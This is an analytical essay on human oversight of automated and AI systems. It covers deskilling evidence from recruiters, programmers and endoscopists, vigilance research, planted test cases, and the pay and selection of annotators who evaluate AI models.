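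Education is the most serious difficulty. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, about half of the gap disappears, and chance could explain the rest. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would hurt young people in jobs that need degrees. But language models may also be best at replacing the knowledge people learn at college. Adjusting for education would then also remove part of AI's effect. The gap also appears among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so problems with college education cannot explain all of it.

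Earlier overhiring explains part of the decline. Between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, employment of young people grew about 13 percentage points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones. It has since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 brought relative employment below its starting point. Frank and colleagues (2026), whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, also found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, so a longer-running cause may have contributed too.

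Researchers disagree more about remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. They suggest the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, and classified people as junior by role instead of age.

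The national gap may be much smaller than the gap in the ADP figures. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024, with a range from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The comparable ADP figure was 13.2 points less. ADP's clients tend to be larger firms, and their workers are more often in exposed occupations. Large firms may have cut entry-level hiring more than others, but that would not make the ADP figures representative of the whole country.

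Studies that find little effect often look at a different group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves find no widespread job losses across all ages. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, cites two studies that found almost no effect on the earnings of senior workers in exposed occupations up to 2024, although early-career hiring was shrinking. These results can all be right because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large change among them barely affects the total.

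### Fewer computer science students

Young people can also avoid an occupation before any employer rejects them. Enrolment in American computer science programmes fell in the autumn of 2026.

Most students who began a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030, so the fall in computing enrolment cannot explain why firms hired fewer young programmers in 2023. It is more likely a response to the weak job market and to fear of AI. As with the medical students who avoided radiology, enrolment figures do not show whether the missing students would have been good at the work. Those who chose computing mainly for the salary may go elsewhere first, which would leave a more interested group, but the most able may also go first because they have the widest choice of other subjects.

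### Pay and seniority as measures of checking skill

Pay within an occupation is probably related to skill. Kogan and colleagues got similar results when they ranked workers by pay after adjusting for age, sex, region and other differences, so their ranking does not simply reflect those differences. But pay measures what an employer values in the whole job. A call centre agent may earn more because she sells more, and a programmer because he writes code quickly, even if neither is good at finding a machine's mistakes.

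Age and years of experience are also weak measures of how well someone can oversee automation. Among airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of hand-flying accuracy than total hours. Payroll records would put two older programmers of the same age in the same group, even if one has reviewed other people's code for years and may be a better checker than the other, who has worked alone.

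Sweden has measures of cognitive and non-cognitive skills for many of its workers. Edin and colleagues used these to check that people in declining occupations were similar to others before the decline. Researchers could use the same measures to find out whether the people who stay differ from those who leave. They would be a better indicator of ability than pay, but general ability is not the same as being able to find an error in a particular machine's work.

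### More experienced now, fewer experienced people later

An occupation that hires fewer beginners becomes more experienced on average. If experienced people are better checkers, oversight may improve for some years. The table shows a hypothetical occupation in which everyone works for 40 years and counts as experienced after 10. Employers used to hire 100 beginners a year and now hire 80.

| Years since the cut | Still learning | Experienced | Share experienced |
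|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 5 | 900 | 3,000 | 77% |
| 10 | 800 | 3,000 | 79% |
| 20 | 800 | 2,800 | 78% |
| 40 | 800 | 2,400 | 75% |

The share of experienced people is highest after ten years, just before their number starts to fall. After 40 years the share is back to its starting level, but there are 20% fewer experienced people. An employer that tracked only its staff's average experience would see an improvement followed by a return to normal.

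Having fewer overseers could be a serious problem if the amount of machine output to check has grown, but not if machines have by then reduced the need for overseers by as much. The table also assumes that beginners learn as much as before, whereas in the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, people learn more slowly when machines do more of the tasks.

Employers would need a long time to correct a shortage. If they went back after 20 years to hiring 100 beginners a year, the number of experienced people would still fall from 2,800 to 2,600 over the next ten years, because the new recruits would still be learning.

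## Experiments on attention, effort and skill

Employment records mix the effect of who holds a job with the effect of the job on the people in it. Experiments can separate the two by randomly assigning people to work with different machines. The groups then start out much alike, so later differences come mainly from the working conditions. But most such experiments last only an hour or two, so they are better suited to studying effort than skills that fade over years.

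### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) asked whether people work less carefully when they have a better machine. In his model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good. An AI system gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. The density of scores is a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1 − s)^(a−1) for bad ones. When a is 1, the score contains no information. As a rises, good candidates score closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0.

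The recruiter can act on the score alone, or make an effort and learn whether the candidate is good. A correct decision adds 1 to her payoff, and the effort subtracts C. She therefore makes the effort only if, given the score, the chance that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C.

A better AI makes fewer mistakes in the cases she leaves to it, but she also leaves more cases to it. The table shows the net effect if half of the candidates are good and C is 0.1.

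| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter examines herself | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% makes the final decisions worse. The recruiter values the effort she saves more than she dislikes the extra mistakes, as in Huang and colleagues' model of checking. The recruiter model overstates what human effort can achieve, because it assumes that a recruiter who tries always finds the right answer.

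To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing platform for an hour each and gave them 44 job applications. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' mathematics, so he knew each candidate's true ability. The recruiters had to pick candidates good enough at mathematics for a software job, and they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI or with a system that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He told those with AI how accurate their system was and let them practise using it, with feedback, before the 32 applications that counted.

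The table adds the estimated effect of each system to the average for recruiters without AI. It leaves out 19 people who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on a 10-point scale that includes confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

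Recruiters clearly spent more time on each application with the 75% system than with the 85% one, but there was no clear difference in how often they clicked to see more of an application. The evidence that accuracy differed is weak. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed between the two imperfect systems about 6% of the time on the 10-point scale, and about half the time in the share of correct decisions.

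The paper's title also fits the results less well than it seems to. A recruiter who was asleep in the title's sense, accepting every recommendation from the 85% system, would have been right about 85% of the time. The recruiters in the experiment overruled it in a quarter of cases and were right only 74% of the time. The averages imply that roughly seven in ten of these interventions were mistakes. Even recruiters who knew that their system was almost never wrong overruled it 15% of the time. The recruiters needed to know when to accept a recommendation, which is also part of the skill of checking.

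The two imperfect systems probably differed in more than accuracy. By the same arithmetic, recruiters overruled about half of the 85% system's wrong recommendations and more than nine-tenths of the 75% system's. The weaker system's mistakes may have been easier to spot. If so, that explains some of its advantage, and an employer would not get the same benefit from every less accurate AI.

Experienced recruiters gained 3.1 percentage points from the 75% system, and less experienced ones gained 0.4. With the perfect system, experienced recruiters gained less than the others (10.9 points against 16.8) because they were more willing to trust their own judgement. Both differences could be due to chance, but they suggest the best person to oversee a machine may depend on how good the machine is.

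### Which cases to give to people

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) looked for the same loss of effort in a different task. They paid people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a bonus for each correct answer. Participants could look things up. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true.

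People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it an even chance. Across all statements, seeing the AI's probability had a much smaller effect. Participants who saw it took 45 seconds per statement instead of 48, and used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast this modest drop with the fall of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment, but that figure is the difference between his two imperfect systems. Compared with having no AI, his 85% system cut the time by only 7%, which could be chance. The two experiments therefore give fairly similar estimates of how much a good AI reduces effort. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent ten extra seconds when they had a mediocre AI, but Agarwal and colleagues found no similar increase.

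The lost effort did little damage in the fact-checking task. Seeing the AI's probability made people's own information slightly worse, mainly for statements the AI rated as probably false. Overconfidence did more harm. Statements that participants called definitely false were true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise participants' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their tendency to give the AI too little weight would raise it by 0.1. The participants were amateurs, whereas earlier work found that professional radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but distrusted the AI.

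People who saw the AI's probability did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were the better judges when the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%. The best policy is therefore to let the AI decide when it is confident and let people decide the rest. In a second experiment with other participants, this policy was accurate on 74.9% of statements. The AI alone would have been accurate on 73.3%, people deciding every statement with the AI's help on 72.3%, and people without help on 68.9%. Showing people the AI's probability made almost no difference in the uncertain cases.

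The benefit of involving people shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly with internet access. Only 14% of statements would go to people, compared with 45.5% before, and people would add 0.4 percentage points to accuracy, down from 2.3. If people had the final say on every statement, they would reduce accuracy to 83.0%. The projection assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

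Under this division of labour, the remaining overseers would see only doubtful cases instead of checking everything. Nobody would see the AI's confident mistakes, so someone would have to keep testing whether statements it rates 95% likely are true 95% of the time. Doubtful cases might hold the overseers' attention better than watching a machine that is nearly always right, but they would no longer learn from the easy cases.

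### Learning to code with AI

A short experiment can measure how skill grows if the skill is new to every participant. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

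The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a gap that would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner (InfoQ, 2026), but that difference could easily be due to chance. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ describes them as mostly junior engineers. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

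The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), the skill in the quiz closest to checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators.

Recordings of the sessions showed large differences within the AI group. Twelve people had the AI write or fix most of their code, at least by the second task, and the average quiz score for each style of doing this was below 40%. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and the average for each of these styles was 65% or higher. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. To test whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to assign people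 to do it.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the gap might shrink or grow over months of work. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn compared with an engineer who expects to maintain the code for years. But the temptation to let the AI do the work was evidently strong. In two of the pilot studies, between 25% and 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and Shen and Tamkin moved to a platform where they could watch screen recordings.

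### Endoscopists before and after AI

The coding trial is about people who never acquired a skill. The best-known evidence on losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors usually measure quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

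*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks suspicious areas on the screen. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether it was on, so doctors could not reserve it for difficult patients. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction.

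| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). New doctors cannot explain the fall, because the study included only doctors who worked in both periods. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall persisted when the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and for patients' age and sex.

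Unlike the recruiters and programmers, these doctors had no randomly chosen comparison group that never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible causes. Differences between patients are hard to rule out because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was the cause in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have found less. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

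The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may mainly have missed small ones. However, advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to detect a modest change. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply to letters about the study.

If AI did cause the fall, it may have changed how the doctors paid attention rather than eroded their skill. They had been practising medicine for 28 years on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. In one of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI to mark something may search less actively when it is off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job, such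 as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Once doctors stop using AI, either habit should disappear faster than a lost skill would return.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

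| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The less experienced Norwegians also gained many months of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

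A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline over about three years. Sinonquel, in *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. According to Pedersen and colleagues' description of the study, doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster when working without AI after the tool was introduced, while those who found few did not. If that is right, the same tool could widen the gap between strong and weak overseers even when nobody joins or leaves. But doctors could have improved over three years for many other reasons.

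### Vigilance and the clock test

Recruiters and endoscopists have something to do on every case, but overseers of a reliable system may wait hours for anything to happen. If some people can stay alert that long, employers could try to hire them.

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simplified version of the job. A pointer moved around a blank clock face, one small step every second. A few times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it took a double step, and the person watching had to press a key. The test lasted two hours. In results published in 1948, people missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

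Mackworth also found that the decline largely disappeared if people heard after each signal whether they had caught it, or if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Both remedies change the job without changing who does it. They may not work as well for an overseer of AI, because the double step in Mackworth's test is obvious to anyone looking, while even an attentive person can miss a wrong clause in a contract.

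People differ a good deal in vigilance, and those who do well at a task on one day tend to do well at it on another. Employers can therefore select people for a particular task, but performance on one vigilance task often predicts performance on a different one poorly. In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman found that people's performance was more strongly correlated between tasks with similar demands, such as two tasks that both require comparing what they see with a standard held in memory.

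How much an employer gains from a test depends heavily on how strongly its scores correlate with performance on the job. Suppose catch rates on the job have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the employer hires the half of applicants who score best. If the correlation is 0.7, the recruits' average catch rate will be about 5.6 points higher than the average for all applicants. If it is 0.2, the gain is only about 1.6 points. A test for people who will check AI translations should therefore consist of checking AI translations, preferably for as long as a normal shift. A quick general test of attention is cheaper but may barely raise the catch rate of the people hired.

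### Boredom and the ability to take over

Personality questionnaires are even cheaper. Psychologists measure boredom proneness, a lasting tendency to become bored, by asking people whether statements about boredom are true of them. In *Watching the Clock*, Kass and colleagues (2001) found that boredom proneness predicted performance on a vigilance task early on but not later, when an employer would most want to know who was still paying attention. Perhaps nearly everyone is bored by then, whatever their personality.

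Bhana's study came closer to real oversight by comparing airline pilots' proneness to boredom with their complacency about automation. Such questionnaires record how pilots see themselves, and a pilot who admits to being bored may still notice a failing instrument. Employed pilots also have less reason to hide their boredom than applicants for a monitoring job, who can easily guess the right answer. Those applicants resemble the workers in Valenzuela-Stookey's model who would say they don't mind checking if it got them a lighter load.

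Missy Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, has studied boredom in supervisory control, where a person oversees automated systems and steps in occasionally. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), she and her colleagues had people oversee several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted almost half the time.

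The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1% lower, although he was distracted for almost a third of the time. He checked the system at regular intervals and paid just enough attention to help when needed. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, so an employer who hired only people who never looked away would have rejected most of the best overseers. However, checking at intervals works only if problems can wait until the next check. Someone who checks every five minutes can't be relied on to fix a failure within thirty seconds.

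Conscientious people tended to do well in the experiment. Cummings thought they might be good at watching a nuclear reactor but was unsure they would do as well in a military setting, where the operator may have to use a weapon. A person can tolerate monotony because she is careful or because she does not much care what happens on the screen, and a short interview may not reveal which. A patient person also may not act quickly and well in an emergency.

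Suppose Dana notices 95% of failures and handles 70% of those correctly, while Eve notices 80% and handles 90% of those correctly. Dana resolves 66.5% of all failures and Eve resolves 72%, but an employer who tested only vigilance would pick Dana. The NASA pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator were much like Dana. Almost all noticed that an instrument was wrong, but many had trouble with what came next. A better selection test would run for several quiet hours and end with a failure that the candidate has to diagnose and fix. Such a test is expensive, which may be acceptable for reactor operators but probably isn't for people who check invoices.

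A team can also divide the work between a patient watcher and a skilled troubleshooter, but the troubleshooter then gets out of practice too, as Bainbridge objected.

### Planted test cases

Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain a bomb or a gun. To make threats appear more often, a system called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. If the screener flags it, a message explains that it was a test, and if she misses it, the system tells her so. This gives her the feedback that helped Mackworth's participants, and it gives her employer a record of how many threats she finds.

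In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found a similar problem in newly trained airport screeners. People who rarely see a target become reluctant to report one, even if they can still tell a target from a harmless object. When targets are frequent, people report them more readily, so they catch more real threats but also raise more false alarms. An employer who plants test cases should therefore count false alarms as well as threats caught.

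In the earlier breast screening example, software marked 900 scans as low risk and only one of them showed cancer. Adding nine scans with known cancers would raise the frequency of cancer from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 91 and would increase the reading by 1%. The reader would also have a reason to look carefully at every scan, because any of them might be a test.

Planted cases have to resemble the errors that matter. If screeners can recognise a fake by its sharp edges, they learn to find fakes rather than real targets. This is harder with AI, because an employer can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, and a new version of the system may make different ones. Past mistakes that someone caught by luck are a good source of cases, but they leave out the mistakes nobody caught.

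Measuring each checker's skill also takes more planted errors than keeping checkers alert. Suppose one checker catches 90% of errors and another catches 80%. With 20 planted errors each, the weaker checker scores at least as well as the stronger one about a quarter of the time. With 50 each, this happens one time in ten, and with 200, almost never. An employer that plants one error a day for each checker would need most of a working year to tell the two apart with confidence, so bonuses or dismissals based on a month's results would depend largely on luck.

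## The people who evaluate AI systems

An employer can plant test cases only if it knows the right answers. Much of what a chatbot writes, such as legal advice or a reply to someone in distress, has no answer key, so developers pay people to decide which answers are good. These people are called annotators, as is anyone paid to label data or judge an AI system's output. Like other overseers, they look for a machine's mistakes, but their judgements also help to train the machine, so a change in who the annotators are can change how it behaves.

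### How judgements reach a model

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then use people's judgements to steer it towards better answers. In one common method, annotators compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. From many such choices, the developer builds a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If a share p of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be higher than B's by

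ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Suppose annotators compare two answers to a legal question, one fluent but containing a mistake and the other plain but correct. Those who spot the mistake choose the correct answer. Of those who miss it, 60% choose the fluent one.

| Annotators who spot the mistake | Annotators who choose the wrong answer | Score of the wrong answer minus score of the correct one |
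|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 20% | 48% | −0.08 |
| 10% | 54% | +0.16 |

If fewer than one in six annotators spot the mistake, training rewards it. The share who spot it could fall that low because lawyers left the pool, which is a composition effect, or because the same lawyers had less time to read.

People also judge finished models. Developers use their ratings to compare two systems and to check whether another language model can do the rating instead. If the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, a faulty model gets much the same score as a sound one.

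Evaluating AI systems has come to involve more than choosing between two answers. For *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. Some write rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good answer contains. Others grade the rubrics or use them to grade answers. Some write the ideal answer or explain each step they took to reach it. Others look for requests that will make the model fail. Dzieza attributes the change to a worry that simple grading produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful.

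Rubrics make graders more consistent, but they also concentrate influence in the people who write them. If a rubric leaves out an important legal exception, every grader who follows the rubric may reward answers that omit the exception.

### From crowd workers to specialists

Researchers used to buy most of their labels from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for many clients. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice partly to a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, which found that the combined judgements of non-experts could match those of experts on language tasks. By 2023, Gilardi and colleagues had found that early chatbots agreed with reference labels more often than crowd workers did. This gave developers reason to shift their spending on human work from labels that a model could supply to judgements that it could not.

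The clearest example of the change is at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in September 2025. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, xAI had about 1,500 annotators, whom it calls AI tutors, including about 700 added since February. On a Thursday night it told them to take several tests by the next morning. That Friday night it dismissed at least 500, saying it no longer needed most generalists, who did broad tasks such as annotating videos. It also announced a tenfold expansion of its team of specialists in fields such as medicine and finance.

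The employer chose this composition effect, which presumably raised the team's average knowledge of specialist subjects. It is less clear how much the tests contributed. Just over 200 people completed them, while about 1,000 kept their jobs. If those figures are right, most of those who stayed had not completed the tests, so xAI must have relied on other information too.

The tests also covered more than professional knowledge. Gazetteer SF's *Specialize or die* lists coding, finance and AI safety among the subjects, along with "shitposting and doomscrolling" and the personality of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Knowing a subject is different from being good at checking answers about it. A doctor who passes a medical exam may still overlook a wrong dose in the fortieth answer of the day.

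### What the work pays

Other developers find specialists through marketplaces. The best known is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It began supplying training data after AI developers asked it for professionals. By April 2026, it was placing tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Its rival Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees.

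Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reported that Mercor was paying its workers over $1.5 million a day in November 2025. Dzieza gives a later figure of about 30,000 professionals working each week. The two figures imply average pay of roughly $350 a week, or seven hours' work at $50 an hour. For most of these workers, this is a side job or an unreliable main one.

Hourly rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes October 2026 advertisements aimed at civil rights lawyers. Futurism reports on a woman with a doctorate who was living on food stamps when she applied to Mercor.

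| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyer, advertised in October 2026 | $400 | PYMNTS |
| AI tutor at xAI, September 2025 | $45–100 | Entrepreneur |
| Mercor job sought by a woman with a doctorate | $55 | Futurism |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta, through Mercor | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |

The last row gives two pay rates for one job because Mercor ended a project early, while about 5,000 people were tagging videos, and then invited them to do the same work for 24% less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed from Mercor said that pay fell, targets tightened and demands grew as projects went on. Futurism cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman, in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. A rate of $400 an hour is therefore not representative of what annotators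 earn as a group.

### Who takes the work and who keeps it

High pay attracts some professionals with good jobs, who moonlight as annotators. Many others do the work because they have few other options left, sometimes because of AI. Dzieza interviewed a graphic designer who had lost 85% of her work within a year, and a television writer whose former employer now drafts episodes with ChatGPT.

Annotators who lost work to automation may be excellent judges of AI output. An illustrator whose clients switched to cheaper machines can still recognize a bad illustration. But like the former manual operators Bainbridge described, these annotators learned their professions by doing the work. If they now spend most of their time grading a machine, their skill may fade, and fewer beginners may be learning the job that builds it.

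Managers make a second selection among the workers who stay, replacing those who miss their targets with new recruits. Chris, a television writer, saw colleagues mention on the company's chat system that they had gone over the target time on a difficult task. They were gone by the next day. A target like this favours fast workers over careful ones, and it also favours those who hide how long they take. Chris switched off the monitoring software while he read the instructions, and worked unpaid when a task ran over.

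The supervisor therefore sees a workforce that meets its targets, but cannot easily tell who is skilled, who works unpaid hours and who has stopped checking carefully. Dzieza's interviews show how these pressures work but not how common they are, because he did not choose his interviewees at random. Nobody measured how well the workers judged answers before and after the targets changed.

### Independence, motivation and range of backgrounds

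The people who evaluate AI systems are often more expert than those they replaced, whereas the usual worry about automation is that less expert people end up checking the machine. Their expertise should help them catch errors that only a professional would notice, but it may not give them the other qualities that make a group of judges useful.

Independence is one of these, because a judge can report an unwelcome result more freely if she doesn't risk her income. Annotators at Mercor often don't know whose model they are judging, and their contracts forbid them to reveal the client if they find out, even to colleagues. Projects stop without warning. Gazetteer SF reports that, in September 2025, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs during an effort to form a union. Crowd workers had little security either, so the move to specialists may not have made annotators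 less independent, but high pay has not solved the lack of independence.

Motivation also varies. Katya, a writer whom Dzieza interviewed, enjoyed her first project and said it was "like having a real job". Another worker quoted a film-maker who said it felt like "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave". Someone who thinks this way has a reason to do the work badly, but the workers in the feature mostly describe trying desperately to keep the work. Fear of dismissal makes people work harder on whatever the employer measures. If that is speed, their checking may get worse.

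The range of evaluators' backgrounds matters most when there is no single right answer. Katya's second project included judging whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate in conversations that seemed to come largely from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. A group of American copywriters might agree with one another and still misjudge what those users would find polite.

A varied group can also do better on questions of fact. Suppose five generalists each answer 70% of questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. A majority vote among them is correct 84% of the time. Now suppose five specialists each answer 80% correctly but trained in the same way and all make the same mistakes. Their majority vote is still correct only 80% of the time. Real specialists do not share every mistake, so they would usually do better, but the example shows why a developer that hires more specialists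 should still hire them from different places.

Hiring by test can unintentionally narrow the range of backgrounds among the people hired. Shannon Liss-Riordan, a labour lawyer, told Gazetteer SF that a company can face a discrimination claim if its criteria for dismissing people disproportionately affect women or employees of colour. She did not say that xAI's tests had this effect, and xAI did not answer questions about whether it had checked.

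### What researchers report about annotators

Companies publish little about who their annotators are, but academic papers should be more open. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in major natural language processing (NLP) conferences and journals.

The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details, after being tested on 72 tasks that people had coded by hand. It matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, while two people coding the same task independently matched each other 79.2% of the time.

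| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items they annotated | 86.0% |
| Written guidelines, released to readers | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers usually report whether the annotators were students, crowd workers or experts, but seldom whether they had training or how well they knew the language. Papers also often omit annotators' pay, their social background and how the researchers settled disagreements. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite studies that found that annotators' demographic background affects what they call offensive, and that their social and political attitudes affect what they label as sexist.

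Reporting was worse when people judged a model's output than when they created a dataset, although developers and researchers use those judgements to claim that one model is better than another. Researchers may have taken steps that they didn't report, such as training their annotators carefully. The true reporting rates may be lower than the audit found, because it selected papers that mention annotation in their titles or abstracts.

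Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021, then levelled off after a large professional association introduced a checklist for authors in 2022. Model evaluations, which report less, became much more common, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues considered whether this caused the levelling off. The shift cannot fully explain it, because reporting levelled off at about the same time in both model evaluations and the other kind of study.

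These gaps make it hard to tell whether the pool of annotators has changed. If a 2026 model scores higher than a 2022 model did, it may be better, or its raters may have been easier to please.

### Crowd workers, researchers and language models

The case for replacing crowd workers depends partly on how well they perform. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared them with language models on classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contained negative campaigning. Thirteen models and the three authors, all doctoral students in political science, classified 100 texts from each study using the same instructions. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers and gave each 20 texts.

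They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| | Seven studies on which the students agreed more | Seven studies on which the students agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Students with one another | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with students (all but the oldest model) | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |

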